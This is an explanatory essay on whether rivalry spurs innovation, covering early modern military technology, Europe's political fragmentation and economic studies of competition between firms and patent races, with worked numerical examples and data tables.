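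The evidence that China spent too little is less convincing. In 1776, taxes under central control came to at most about 7 grams of silver per person in China, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England. But Hoffman puts China's population at 259 million, so the emperor's total would have been about 1,800 tonnes of silver, compared with roughly 1,200 tonnes for England, which had fewer than seven million people. Low taxes per person may show that Chinese rulers found it politically hard to raise more, as Hoffman argues, but they do not show that the emperor was poor. The type of enemy China faced seems to be the stronger part of his explanation.

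Tokugawa Japan shows what happened when the fighting stopped. Firearms arrived there in 1543, during generations of civil war, and Japanese armies adopted them quickly. About twenty years before Europeans, they discovered volley fire, in which ranks of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading so that the firing hardly pauses. Three warlords in succession then unified the country, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, kept the peace. They had nobody left to fight at home, and fighting abroad required a large navy. One of the unifiers, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had invaded Korea in 1592 and 1597 but failed for lack of resources, especially ships. In the model, the need for a large navy corresponds to a high b. If b is 30 instead of 10, even two equally matched rulers will not fight over a prize smaller than 120.

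Innovation of this kind stopped, and taxes gradually fell as a share of farm output. Hoffman points out that the shoguns disarmed the population but kept their own guns and required lords to have them, contrary to a popular story that they gave up guns altogether. Japanese culture also continued to value martial skill. Japan is one of his best cases because the same society improved its weapons during war and stopped soon after peace came. Hoffman also says that peace made the Japanese people better off, which complicates the view that the end of rivalry is a loss.

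India met three of the conditions. Its rulers fought constantly, used gunpowder and could easily acquire advances from one another, but they did not spend enough. New states struggled to control revenue that remained in local hands, which made it politically harder to fund wars. Powerful families also fought over inheritance, so a victor could not count on keeping what he had won, which made winning less valuable. The British East India Company, by contrast, had its own financial system and had won over landowners in the rich Ganges plain, so it could hire away the best officers and their troops.

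This explanation fits, but Hoffman has no tax data for India, the case he relies on most to argue against the simple competition story. Imports might also explain part of India's record. A prince who can hire a European gunner has less reason to pay for his own experiments, although this would matter less if innovation was only a by-product of fighting, as it is in the model.

The Ottoman Empire spent too little on war and made too little use of gunpowder. Frontier raids required cavalry, which made up over 77% of its army even in the eighteenth century, compared with under 27% in France. It also had to maintain galleys, an old type of warship that could carry only a few guns without exhausting the rowers. Its tax revenue in the eighteenth century was below the median for the major European powers. Russia had similar problems while its main enemies on land were the nomadic Tatars, but it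 later brought in western experts and drafted serfs into a large army. The Ottomans lost 30% of their 23 wars in 1500–1699 and 56% of their nine wars in the next century, while Russia's losses fell from 36% of 11 wars to 12% of 17. The contrast supports Hoffman's point that frequent war was not enough, though the number of wars is small.

The fourth condition mattered because making advanced weapons required skilled workers as well as a design. In the eighteenth century, a Swiss founder perfected a method of casting cannons solid and then boring them out, which made them more accurate and reduced the number that failed in testing. To get the process, Spain had to hire him along with a whole group of skilled workers he brought with him, and he obtained the right to impose heavy penalties on any who quit. Moving such a team to India or China would have been much harder, so rulers there could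 buy European guns and still fall further behind in making them.

### Prices and firing rates

Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, uses weapon prices to estimate how much weapons production improved. If a cannon becomes cheaper compared with wages, metal, wood and the cost of equipment, its makers must be getting more out of the same inputs. This holds only if gunmakers compete freely, so that prices stay close to costs, and he argues that most of them did. As a check, he compares weapons with spades in England and nails in France, which were ordinary goods made in a similar way. The table gives his estimates of productivity growth, in percent per year.

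| Weapon | Years | Measured against input costs | Measured against spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3 |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8 |

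Productivity in large pre-industrial sectors usually grew by no more than about 0.1% a year, which adds about 10% over a century. At 0.6%, the gain is about 80%. Even in English farming, which did unusually well, the rate was only 0.2 to 0.3%. But some of the estimates for weapons are based on very few prices. The comparison with spades uses seven for English muskets and ten for English artillery. The lowest figure, for French muskets, is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but errors alone are unlikely to have produced such a consistent pattern.

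These figures omit several gains. Prices usually appear in the records only after a weapon has been in use for some time, when its makers have already learned the easiest lessons. Hoffman found one early case, the small bronze handguns that Frankfurt bought between 1399 and 1431. Productivity there grew by about 3% a year as metalworkers learned to use less copper, even though early guns often exploded.

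The figures also omit improvements in weapons' effectiveness. Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman in 1600 fired 0.2 successful shots a minute on average, because only two soldiers in five had guns and half the shots misfired. The rate rose to 0.67 by 1700 and 2.0 by 1750. Flintlocks, which did not need a lighted cord, account for about 13% of the increase. Other inventions mattered more. Ramrods and paper cartridges made loading faster, and bayonets let musketeers replace pikemen, so every infantryman could carry a gun. A tenfold rise in 150 years is 1.5% a year. In his 2012 article, Hoffman describes the rise more cautiously as a factor of "6 or more" but keeps the rate of 1.5%, although a sixfold rise would give only 1.2%. He also finds in that article that English warships' firepower, relative to their crews and size, grew by 0.4% a year between 1588 and 1680.

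The main European powers were at war 66% of the time in 1600–1650 but only 43% of the time in 1700–1750. Yet the French firing rate grew faster in the later period, by about 2.2% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century compared with 1.2% a year in the seventeenth. The frequency of war alone therefore cannot explain the pace of improvement. In Hoffman's model, spending matters more than the number of years at war, and French taxes per person rose nearly fourfold between 1578 and 1776. This is consistent with the faster improvement, but better metalworking or engineering that owed little to war could also explain it. Hoffman does not test whether productivity rose faster after periods of heavy fighting, so the data do not directly show what caused the improvement.

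The comparison with Asia is weaker still, because nobody has found enough prices there to calculate growth rates. Hoffman has two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630, both from the same official. Relative to the cost of food, they are about three to nine times as high as prices in France and England. The later price may be for a special weapon, and he draws no firm conclusions from the comparison. The direction of trade is better evidence. European guns, gunmakers and officers went to Asia, while almost no advanced gunpowder technology came the other way. In 1572, Venetian gunfounders judged the metal in cannons captured from the Ottomans at the battle of Lepanto to be so poor that they had to melt the cannons down and add new metal.

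### Glory, the steppe and the model's starting points

Hoffman expanded his argument in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), which several scholars reviewed under the same title. Peter Turchin, whose work on military technology in 35 regions did not measure rivalry directly, considers the theory one of the better argued ones. But he rejects the idea that a special love of glory set European rulers apart, and asks whether Genghis Khan or Hideyoshi glorified war any less than Louis XIV. He thinks intense war selects for warlike societies because those are the ones that survive. In Europe, the number of independent polities fell from more than 500 in 1450 to about 30 in 1914.

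This objection does little to weaken the model, which requires a valuable prize but not that Europeans valued it more than anyone else did. It does draw attention to the losers, because hundreds of smaller states disappeared, while large kingdoms could survive a defeat, copy the winner and fight again, as the model assumes. Such a tournament tends to eliminate its contestants, and it would have ended if one state had absorbed all the others.

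Turchin also strengthens the argument with a comparison within China. He writes that guns there developed rapidly only when the country was divided, mainly around the fall of the Yuan dynasty and again around the fall of the Ming, and stagnated once a new dynasty had unified it. Like the Japanese case, this compares one society with itself, so a fixed difference between Chinese and European culture cannot explain the change. However, he has not measured the pace of improvement, and he proposes testing the theory with historical data.

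Walter Scheidel (2017), a historian at Stanford University, calls the case powerful but thinks Hoffman dismisses geography too quickly. Western Europe was far better sheltered from steppe nomads than the other regions Hoffman considers, so its rulers were less likely to need cavalry tactics against them, be conquered by them, or build a large empire for defence. If Scheidel is right, the four conditions are linked, because distance from the steppe helped to produce both heavy use of guns and lasting division. Hoffman's mechanism could still be correct, but it would have its origins more in geography than in the accidents of political history that he emphasises.

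### Better guns, richer countries and the cost of war

Rapid progress in weapons does not show that rivalry made the whole economy more inventive. The abstract of Hoffman's article lists "even the Industrial Revolution" among the consequences of Europe's military lead, and the publisher of Hoffman's book claims that this lead helped determine which economies industrialised first. The economic historian Jari Eloranta (2016) finds the connection "a bit harder to verify". Military work can produce techniques that civilians use, but it also takes money, metal and skilled people away from other work. A country that spends a quarter of its income on war needs very large civilian benefits to gain overall. In another review, Guillaume Daudin (2016) says Hoffman does not argue that war, conquest and empire helped Europe become richer. The price data cannot settle the question because they cover only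 arms and a few comparison goods.

In the model, even the rulers waste most of the prize. With P at 100 and both costs at 1, each spends 25 on the war and 10 on the fixed cost. Together they spend 70 to decide who gets the 100, which an unopposed ruler would have taken for 10. This calculation counts only the rulers' costs, not the harm to people whom armies killed or impoverished, or the harm that victors did abroad. Hoffman suggests that the military was the most dynamic part of the European economy before industrialisation, but only if one sets aside the harm its wars caused.

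Much of that harm fell on people outside the tournament. Hoffman told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". Armed ships could prey on trade as far away as Southeast Asia, and a small garrison in a European-style fortress could hold a port without a large army. European diseases were a major reason for the conquest of the Americas, but the weapons helped Europeans to seize territory and build colonial empires, and Hoffman counts the slave trade among the consequences. Most of the people Europeans conquered overseas lacked the European rulers' ability to copy a rival's latest weapons fairly cheaply.

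## Many rival states and the freedom to innovate in Europe

Historians have argued that Europe's political fragmentation, its lasting division among several independent states, did more than produce better guns. Eric Jones called this arrangement the "states system" and argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that it contributed to Europe's economic take-off. Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel have since developed the thesis in different directions. In a VoxEU column, Mokyr describes a rough consensus that fragmentation did Europe considerable harm through war, protectionism and poor coordination, but that its benefits were larger in the very long run.

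### Emulation, exit and the missing censor

The thesis combines three mechanisms that are easily confused. One is emulation between rulers. Mokyr's example is Peter the Great's reforms in Russia, and Scheidel adds the ocean voyages of the European powers, which kept sending ships because their rivals did. The Ming emperors of China also sent out large fleets in the early fifteenth century, but the voyages brought no material gain. They ended when opinion at court changed, and there was no rival Chinese court to continue them.

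Another mechanism is exit, since a scholar or craftsman whom one ruler persecutes or underpays can move to another state. The Swiss gunfounder who took his team to Spain moved for money, and others moved for safety.

The last mechanism is that no authority could suppress an idea everywhere in Europe. After the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, he spent the rest of his life under house arrest in Italy, but sympathisers smuggled his books out and publishers in Protestant cities printed them. The banned *Dialogo* was republished in Strasbourg in 1635, and the *Discorsi*, his work on mechanics, appeared in Leiden in 1638. Other states were useful to publishers even in the fairly tolerant Dutch Republic, where Spinoza's publisher printed the *Tractatus* in Amsterdam but put "Hamburg" on the title page to mislead the censors.

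Only the pressure on rulers to keep up with one another clearly depends on rivalry. As in Hume's version of the argument, two friendly states with different laws could have protected Galileo's book just as well. Refugees also need only a tolerant neighbouring state, although they do better when rulers compete for their services. Evidence that Europe gained from having many governments therefore does not necessarily show that it gained from competition between them, as premise 2 requires.

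### Mokyr's market for ideas

Fragmentation can also discourage invention by leaving each inventor with few customers. In 1769 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that his steam engine was not worth making for only three counties, but was well worth making "for all the world". Mokyr applies the same reasoning to scholarship. A treatise on astronomy takes as much work to write for fifty readers as for five thousand, so a continent of small, closed states would give its scholars little reason to write.

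Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) argues that Europe was politically divided but intellectually united. Educated people shared Latin, a classical heritage and a church that crossed borders. After 1500, printing and better postal services carried their arguments further and faster. Scholars thought of themselves as citizens of a Republic of Letters, an informal community whose members were expected to publish their findings and let anyone challenge them. When William Harvey described the circulation of the blood, physicians across Europe first condemned his theory and eventually accepted it.

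On this account, political fragmentation encouraged innovation only in combination with the Republic of Letters. Fragmentation protected people with unwelcome ideas, and the Republic of Letters gave them an audience large enough to reward the effort. Rivalry between states therefore explains less of Europe's innovation, since half of the explanation is a form of cooperation across their borders.

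The link from scholarship to machines is harder to establish. Mokyr accepts that few eighteenth-century inventions came purely from science and that the number rose rapidly only after 1815, but he argues that craftsmen's improvements, especially in textiles, would have gradually stopped without a growing understanding of nature. Some inventions also had scholarly origins that are easy to overlook. The astronomer Gemma Frisius suggested the idea behind the marine chronometer, a clock for finding a ship's position, about two centuries before the watchmaker John Harrison made one that worked. Such examples show that scholarship helped, but the claim that progress would have stopped without it is counterfactual.

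### Scheidel's escape from empire

Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) places the turning point about a thousand years before the Republic of Letters. In Koyama's summary (*Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, 2021), Rome and Han China once looked much alike, with professional officials, standing armies and regular taxes. Both empires collapsed. The Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, but nobody rebuilt Rome. In western Europe the Roman tax system gradually disappeared, and power spread among landowners, cities and the Catholic Church. Kings who could not simply take money had to bargain for it, which led to parliaments. Scheidel thinks a surviving Roman Empire would have resembled Byzantium, which managed its church, regulated its economy and never developed parliaments or public debt.

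Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, agrees that competition between states was decisive but is not convinced that the division of power within them mattered much. He applies his argument about selection between groups to Europe's states, arguing that the threat of conquest forces rulers, nobles and commoners to share burdens that each would rather leave to someone else. In Poland-Lithuania they failed to share them, and the country's neighbours partitioned it in the eighteenth century. Rivalry therefore plays a much larger role in his account than in Mokyr's.

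### Why Europe stayed divided

China was a single state for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BC to 1911. Jared Diamond popularised the explanation that Europe stayed divided because its land is "fractured" by mountains, forests and jagged coasts. Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with around 6% of Europe.

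Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the explanation by simulation. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 km, roughly a day's walk. Each hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in 500 steps of five years until 1500. Fertile hexagons have more conflicts because they are more tempting to take. When states i and j fight over a border hexagon, state i wins with probability

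Y_i / [(Y_i + Y_j)(1 + d)]

Here Y is the food that all of a state's land can produce, and d measures how much terrain and climate hinder conquest. On easy ground d is zero, so the formula reduces to the tournament formula, and a state three times as productive as its rival wins 75% of the time. For hexagons at the 90th percentile of ruggedness, d is 2. The stronger state then wins 25% of the time and the weaker one about 8%, and in the other two-thirds of cases neither gains land. A winner gains only one hexagon, but the extra food makes its next victory more likely. Hexagons on a state's border can also break away, more often when the border is long. Wars across narrow seas are possible but rarer.

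The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and used the Herfindahl index to measure how unified each region was. The index is the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region, so it is 1 if one state holds everything and 0.2 if five states hold equal parts. China's index passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around AD 500, and ended close to 1. Europe's was still about 0.2 in 1500. They then removed the obstacles and the differences in farmland to see which mattered.

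| Obstacles to conquest | Farmland | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain, climate and sea | Real differences | China unites, Europe stays divided |
| Terrain and sea | Real differences | China unites faster, but Europe ends up more united than in the row above |
| Terrain, climate and sea | Equally fertile everywhere | Nearly the same as the first row |
| None | Real differences | China unites first, Europe a few centuries later |
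| None | Equally fertile everywhere | Both unite at a similar pace |

Obstacles alone can therefore produce the contrast, because of where the mountains are. The Alps and Pyrenees separate regions that could each support a sizeable state, while most of China's mountains lie south and west of the large northern plain. In the model, farmland alone also makes China unite first, because its best land forms a compact block while Europe's is scattered. But scattered farmland only delays European unity. Without obstacles, an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquers the west. The paper's summary, that terrain and farmland can each produce the same result, therefore fits China better than Europe.

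The basic model is less accurate for other continents. It predicts large states in sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues bring the results closer to history by allowing for tropical disease, Africa's relative isolation, the slow spread of maize and the use of bird droppings as fertiliser in Peru. These corrections are reasonable, but the researchers chose them after seeing the errors, so the improved fit is not an independent test of the model.

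The model does not produce a Roman Empire either. Larger empires form around the Mediterranean when the region is given better harvests and Rome a military advantage, but they do not regularly extend beyond the Alps. Rome did have an unusual advantage in manpower, with 5.3% of its population under arms in 225 BC by Koyama's estimate, whereas settled farming societies normally managed less than 1%.

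Turchin doubts that terrain explains much. In an earlier version of the simulation, only one of 49 Chinese unifications began near Xi'an, historically the most common starting point. The published version adds the steppe and the fertile loess soils of the north-west, which puts the plain around Xi'an among the starting points and partly answers his objection. Like Scheidel, he puts more weight on distance from the steppe.

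In earlier work with Chiu Yu Ko and Tuan-Hwee Sng, Koyama modelled the military threat from the steppe. In their model, a strong threat from one direction, such as the nomads north of China, leads to a single empire, while weaker threats from several directions, as in Europe, lead to several states. They also found that war was more common in Europe but that the most devastating premodern wars took place in China. Europe's fragmentation has also been explained by factors other than geography. Grzymala-Busse (2023), in *Tilly Goes to Church*, traces it to religious and medieval roots, and Koyama likewise notes that the Catholic Church kept Europe divided by playing kings against one another.

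These models help explain why Europe had many states, but none of them includes invention, so they don't address whether having many states made Europe more inventive.

### Cities that changed rulers

David Schönholzer and Eric Weese used the growth of cities to look for benefits of competition between states. Schönholzer describes the work in *The entrepreneurial state* (Works in Progress, 2023). They combined an atlas with ten maps of Europe's borders for every year since 1000 with population figures for 2,206 cities. Between 1000 and 1850, about 80% of the cities passed from one state to another at least once, through conquest, revolution, inheritance or treaty.

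Schönholzer and Weese (2022), in *Creative Destruction in the European State System*, found that cities that changed states lost almost 30% of their population relative to cities that did not, although the two groups had grown at the same rate before. The average city recovered within about a century. After separating this temporary loss from the effect of the new government, they found that a change of state was associated with a permanent population gain of 20%. Changes during wartime led to larger losses at first, but cities recovered from them faster.

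Part of the gain came from more effective states taking over more cities. The estimates suggest that moving from no parliament to one that met every year made a state's cities grow almost 9% faster per century. This result supports Scheidel's emphasis on bargaining more than Turchin's doubts about it. But one of Schönholzer's own examples shows a benefit of unity. In the 1690s, merchants on the Rhine had to pay a toll every six miles, and French conquest under Napoleon later ended the tolls.

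The gains also shrank when a city changed hands repeatedly. Prague changed hands several times in 14 years during the Thirty Years' War, and over the seventeenth century it lost more than half of its 100,000 inhabitants. Schönholzer concludes that the "sweet spot" is some competition but not too much. However, his evidence concerns the quality of government, and city population is only an indirect sign of technology. A city can also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, so part of its gain can be another city's loss.

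### Hard cases in Asia

Rivalry between kingdoms encouraged improvement in China's Warring States period (475–221 BC), until one kingdom defeated the rest. The kingdoms rebuilt their governments, and thinkers founded Confucianism, Taoism and other schools. According to the book *Why Europe*, the number of political units in northern China fell from well over a hundred to seven and then to one. The winner, Qin, had built large irrigation works and taken land from nobles to reward successful soldiers. Its rivals tried similar reforms but still lost.

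Song China (960–1279) is harder for the thesis to explain. The Chinese developed movable type, used the magnetic compass at sea and made early gunpowder weapons when no European state was as inventive, so a large empire did not prevent innovation. Koyama replies that this was what the sociologist Jack Goldstone calls an "efflorescence", a burst of growth based on trade and cities that never becomes self-sustaining. The term describes what happened but does not explain it. The Mongols conquered the Song, so nobody can know how long the growth would have continued.

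The Song had rivals and never controlled all of northern China. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count the years after 1127, when the dynasty had lost the north, as a period of fragmentation. Rivalry might therefore explain some Song inventions. But movable type dates from around 1040, when the dynasty still ruled most of the country, and it is hard to see how enemies on the border contributed to printing. The Song record is evidence against any claim that invention required a Europe-like system of states, though it is compatible with the weaker claim that such a system made invention harder to stop.

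India was often divided, yet it did not industrialise first. Mokyr's answer is that fragmentation helps only when ideas have a large market. But Indian scholars in different kingdoms had long shared Sanskrit, and many later shared Persian, so a common learned language alone cannot explain Europe's lead. Mokyr would need to show that Indian scholars were less able than Europeans to publish, travel and criticise one another. Southeast Asia was more fragmented still. In the simulations, its heat and rugged terrain keep most of its states small, while Europe develops several medium-sized ones.

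Size may matter because small states struggle to defend themselves. The city-states of classical Greece and medieval Italy grew rich. Koyama cites an estimate that Britain's income per person did not overtake that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. The city-states' wealth attracted larger neighbours, and eventually they could no longer afford to defend themselves. But Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, finds that small European states continued to thrive through much of the period from 1100 to 1790.

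### When an empire outgrows its rivals

A unified empire can have advantages of its own. Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2023), in *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy*, model states that compete for farmland. As in Kremer's model, the food supply limits population. State i's share of the total land Z is

Z_i/Z = μ_i·N_i^φ / Σ_j μ_j·N_j^φ

where N is a state's population, μ its military power and φ the extent to which superior numbers help it seize land. If φ is below 1, the states coexist. If φ equals 1, the state with the highest product of military power and people fed per unit of land gradually absorbs all the others.

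Suppose there are 100 units of land, and state A can feed three people per unit while state B can feed two. If they are equally strong and numbers give no advantage (φ = 0), each holds half the land and their combined population is 250. If numbers do give an advantage (φ = 1), A takes over and the population rises to 300, because the better farmers now have all the land. But if B has twice A's military power, B takes over instead and the population is 200, compared with 233 if φ were 0. An empire that won by using land well therefore supports more people than the separate states would have, but one that won by force alone may support fewer.

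This model holds farm productivity fixed, so population grows but technology does not. Combined with Kremer's assumption that more people produce more inventions, however, the model implies that a well-run empire could also be more inventive than the states it replaced. *Nation States vs. United Empire* (Chu, 2008) models economic growth directly, with rulers competing over both taxes and military strength. Chu and colleagues report that growth in this model is not always faster under fragmentation. In some cases where it is, Chu finds that the rulers would still prefer a single empire.

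### What one Europe can prove

Sustained industrial growth began only once, and as Koyama points out, there is no control group. Nobody can observe a Europe that stayed united after Rome. Europe also differed from Asia in many other ways, including its marriage customs, overseas colonies, easier access to the Americas and England's coal. Turchin argues that an explanation based entirely on a unique feature of Europe may be true but cannot be tested, because the number of such features is endless.

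To get around this, Scheidel changes as little of history as possible each time and asks what would have happened. He finds few plausible ways that anyone could have rebuilt a lasting empire in Europe after the sixth century. This makes a good case that fragmentation was not an accident, but the method is less useful for judging the effects of fragmentation, since imagining Europe without it means changing a great deal. Turchin would trust such reasoning only if it came from an explicit mathematical model.

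Comparing many societies is more promising. Turchin lists several groups of competing states that innovated quickly, including classical Greece, the Warring States, medieval northern Italy and the trading cities of the Hanseatic League. But historians remember these places partly because they were creative, so the list is likely to make the thesis look stronger than it is. A fairer test would count the inventions in every divided region and every large empire, including those where nothing memorable happened. Until someone does this, the evidence that particular mechanisms operated will be better than the evidence of how much they mattered. Leiden's printers did publish what the Inquisition had tried to suppress, but Koyama, who finds the thesis fairly persuasive, concedes that researchers do not yet know how much fragmentation mattered.

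## Competition between firms and between scientists

Firms are easier to study than states, because economists can compare many industries over many years, count the patents in each, and see what happened after a government opened a market to competition. Even so, economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether competition makes firms more inventive.

### Schumpeter and Arrow

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with market power, the ability to charge well above cost, were responsible for much technical progress. Research is expensive and may fail, so a firm needs profits to pay for it and some assurance that rivals will not copy the results at once. If competition wiped out the profit from every new product, firms would have little reason to develop one.

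In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist's new product partly replaces its old one. Suppose a monopolist earns 8 a year from an old machine and could earn 12 from a better one. The invention is worth only 4 to it, but a newcomer who took over the market with the better machine would gain 12. Economists call this the replacement effect. The effect depends on the monopolist having no reason to fear the newcomer. If the newcomer is about to invent the machine, the monopolist will earn 12 by inventing it first and nothing otherwise, so it has as much reason to hurry as the newcomer.

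Schumpeter's argument is about how much a firm earns after innovating, and Arrow's is about how much more that is than it earned before. Competition can reduce profits both before and after an innovation, so the arguments do not contradict each other. Early statistical studies mostly found less innovation in more competitive industries, while several studies in the 1990s found more.

### Leaders, laggards and tied firms

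In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined the two arguments in one model. Each industry has two firms, whose technology is either equally good or one step apart. The gap never grows wider, because if the leader innovates again, its rival automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore has no reason to innovate until its rival catches up. Competition is weak if firms with equal technology can collude to keep prices high, and strong if they undercut each other.

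Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns 0, and tied firms earn 5 each under weak competition but 1 each under strong competition. A tied firm that pulls ahead gains 5 under weak competition and 9 under strong competition. This increase is called the escape-competition effect, because closely matched rivals have more incentive to innovate when doing so lets them escape low profits. But a laggard that catches up only becomes a tied firm, so stronger competition reduces its gain from 5 to 1. Aghion and colleagues call this reduction the Schumpeterian effect.

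The overall result depends on how many industries are tied, and competition changes this too. Let T be a tied firm's chance of innovating in a year, L a laggard's chance of catching up, and u the share of industries in which the firms are unequal. The mix is stable when as many industries become tied as become unequal:

u·L = (1 − u)·2T

The 2 is there because either tied firm can pull ahead. Adding the two sides gives 4TL/(2T + L) innovations per industry per year.

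Suppose each unit of gain adds one percentage point to a firm's yearly chance of innovating, and laggards get another five points because they can copy some of the leader's technology for free.

| Profit of each tied firm | Tied firm's yearly chance | Laggard's yearly chance | Share of industries that are tied | Innovations per industry per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 10.0 |
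| 4 | 6% | 9% | 43% | 10.3 |
| 3 | 7% | 8% | 36% | 10.2 |
| 2 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9.7 |
| 1 | 9% | 6% | 25% | 9.0 |

Competition increases down the table. When it is weak, tied firms are slow to pull ahead, so many industries are tied, and a little more competition encourages their firms to innovate. When it is strong, one of the tied firms soon pulls ahead and the laggard has little reason to catch up, so in most industries a leader stays ahead under little pressure. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. In the full model, firms also consider the profits they might make in later rounds, but the reasoning is the same.

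The shape depends on how easy copying is. Without the five free points, innovation in this example falls steadily, from 6.7 to 1.9 per century. With twenty free points, it rises steadily, from 14.3 to 19.4. Aghion and colleagues likewise show that innovation can rise throughout, fall throughout, or follow an inverted U. Easy copying helps because it brings laggards back into the contest. It was also one of Hoffman's four conditions for progress in weapons.

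### Evidence from Britain and the United States

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin (profit after the cost of capital, divided by sales), so a value of 1 means that prices just cover costs.

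As competition increased, patenting rose and then fell. The estimated peak was at a profit margin of roughly 5%, close to the median in the data. The estimates imply that, compared with this peak, patenting in the same industry would be about 36% lower with a margin of 10% and about 44% lower with no margin.

Competition might not be the cause, since a successful invention can also reduce competition by giving its owner a lead. The researchers therefore used changes in competition that came from government policy: privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and interventions by Britain's competition authority. This hardly changed the curve. They also found an inverted U when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

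The data also supported the model's predictions that the curve would be steeper in industries where firms had similar productivity, and that the productivity gap between firms would be wider in more competitive industries. Competition therefore tends to undo the similarity between firms that makes it useful, much as wars between European rulers eliminated hundreds of the states that fought them.

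In *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) reanalysed the paper's data. The original curve was a quadratic, which cannot rise and then level off, so it might have shown a decline where there was only a plateau. Gelman replaced it with two slopes joined by a smooth bend and estimated both from the data. He found a probability above 99% that the first slope was upward and the second downward, but this result depended on assuming that the curve had the same shape in every industry. He also remained concerned that patents and profit margins are imperfect measures of innovation and competition, which his reanalysis did not address.

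In *Competition and Innovation*, Hashmi (2013) found that patenting by publicly traded manufacturing firms in the United States fell slightly as competition increased, rather than following the inverted U seen in Britain. He used movements in exchange rates to isolate changes in competition that the firms had not caused. He attributed the difference to British firms being more closely matched than American ones, which would make the escape-competition effect stronger in Britain. He found support for this in the data, but accepted that differences between the samples might also explain the contrast. A model that can fit both an inverted U and a decline is harder to refute, but it implies that the effect of competition depends on how closely matched the rivals are, which can be checked among AI developers too.

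### Competition from Chinese imports

China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 suddenly exposed Western manufacturers to more competition. In *Trade induced technical change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) followed firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. To separate the effect of imports from other changes, they used the removal of quotas on particular products after China joined. They found that the firms most exposed to Chinese imports innovated more.

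Bloom and colleagues attributed around 15% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese competition. About half of this came from changes within firms, and the rest from a shift towards more technologically advanced firms. They found that imports from developed countries had no effect on innovation. They explained the effect of Chinese competition by arguing that some workers and know-how are "trapped" in a firm. When cheap imports make the old product less profitable, the firm gives up less profit by having its engineers design a new one.

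In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues found the opposite in the United States. They matched three decades of patents to the companies that owned them and adjusted for existing trends in each sector. Patenting, sales, profits and research spending all fell in sectors that faced more import competition. The fall was larger among firms that had initially been less profitable. This resembles the discouraged laggards in the model, although a firm with low profits does not necessarily have outdated technology. It also fits Schumpeter's simpler point that firms need profits to pay for research.

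The European result has since become doubtful. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found several coding errors in an important check of the patent results. After correcting the errors, they found no statistically significant relationship between Chinese competition and patents.

They also objected that other parts of the study used the logarithm of 1 plus the number of patents. Researchers add the 1 because zero has no logarithm, but doing so can distort comparisons between firms with many patents and firms with few. Suppose one firm's patents fall from 100 to 6 and another's from 17 to 1, both falls of 94%. After adding 1, the first firm's total falls by a factor of about 14 (from 101 to 7) and the second's by a factor of 9 (from 18 to 2), so the second firm seems to have done better. An earlier draft, *Trade Induced Technological Change* (Campbell and Mau,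 2019), reported that average patents per firm fell by 94% among both the firms most exposed to China and those not exposed, and that the unexposed firms had started with more patents per firm.

A summary in FREE Policy Briefs concludes that Chinese competition probably did not cause a significant rise in European innovation, but calls for more research. The fall in American patenting is the clearer result. However, these studies cover only firms in the importing countries, so they omit any innovation by the Chinese firms that gained their customers.

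### Patent races

Patents can also turn competition between firms into a race. In a model that Glenn Loury published in 1979, several firms seek the same invention, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm pays for its research in advance, which gives it a constant chance of success per year until somebody wins. If there are n firms, the prize is worth V, each firm's chance of success is p per year, and the prize loses value at a rate r for each year of delay, then a firm can expect to win

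V·p/(np + r)

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and loses 5% of its value for each year of delay. Each firm pays 10 for a laboratory with a 10% chance of success per year. The third column below includes the loss from delay.

| Laboratories | Average wait | Expected value of the invention | Cost of all laboratories | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 66.7 | 10 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 80.0 | 20 | 60.0 |
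| 4 | 2.5 years | 88.9 | 40 | 48.9 |
| 9 | 1.1 years | 94.7 | 90 | 4.7 |

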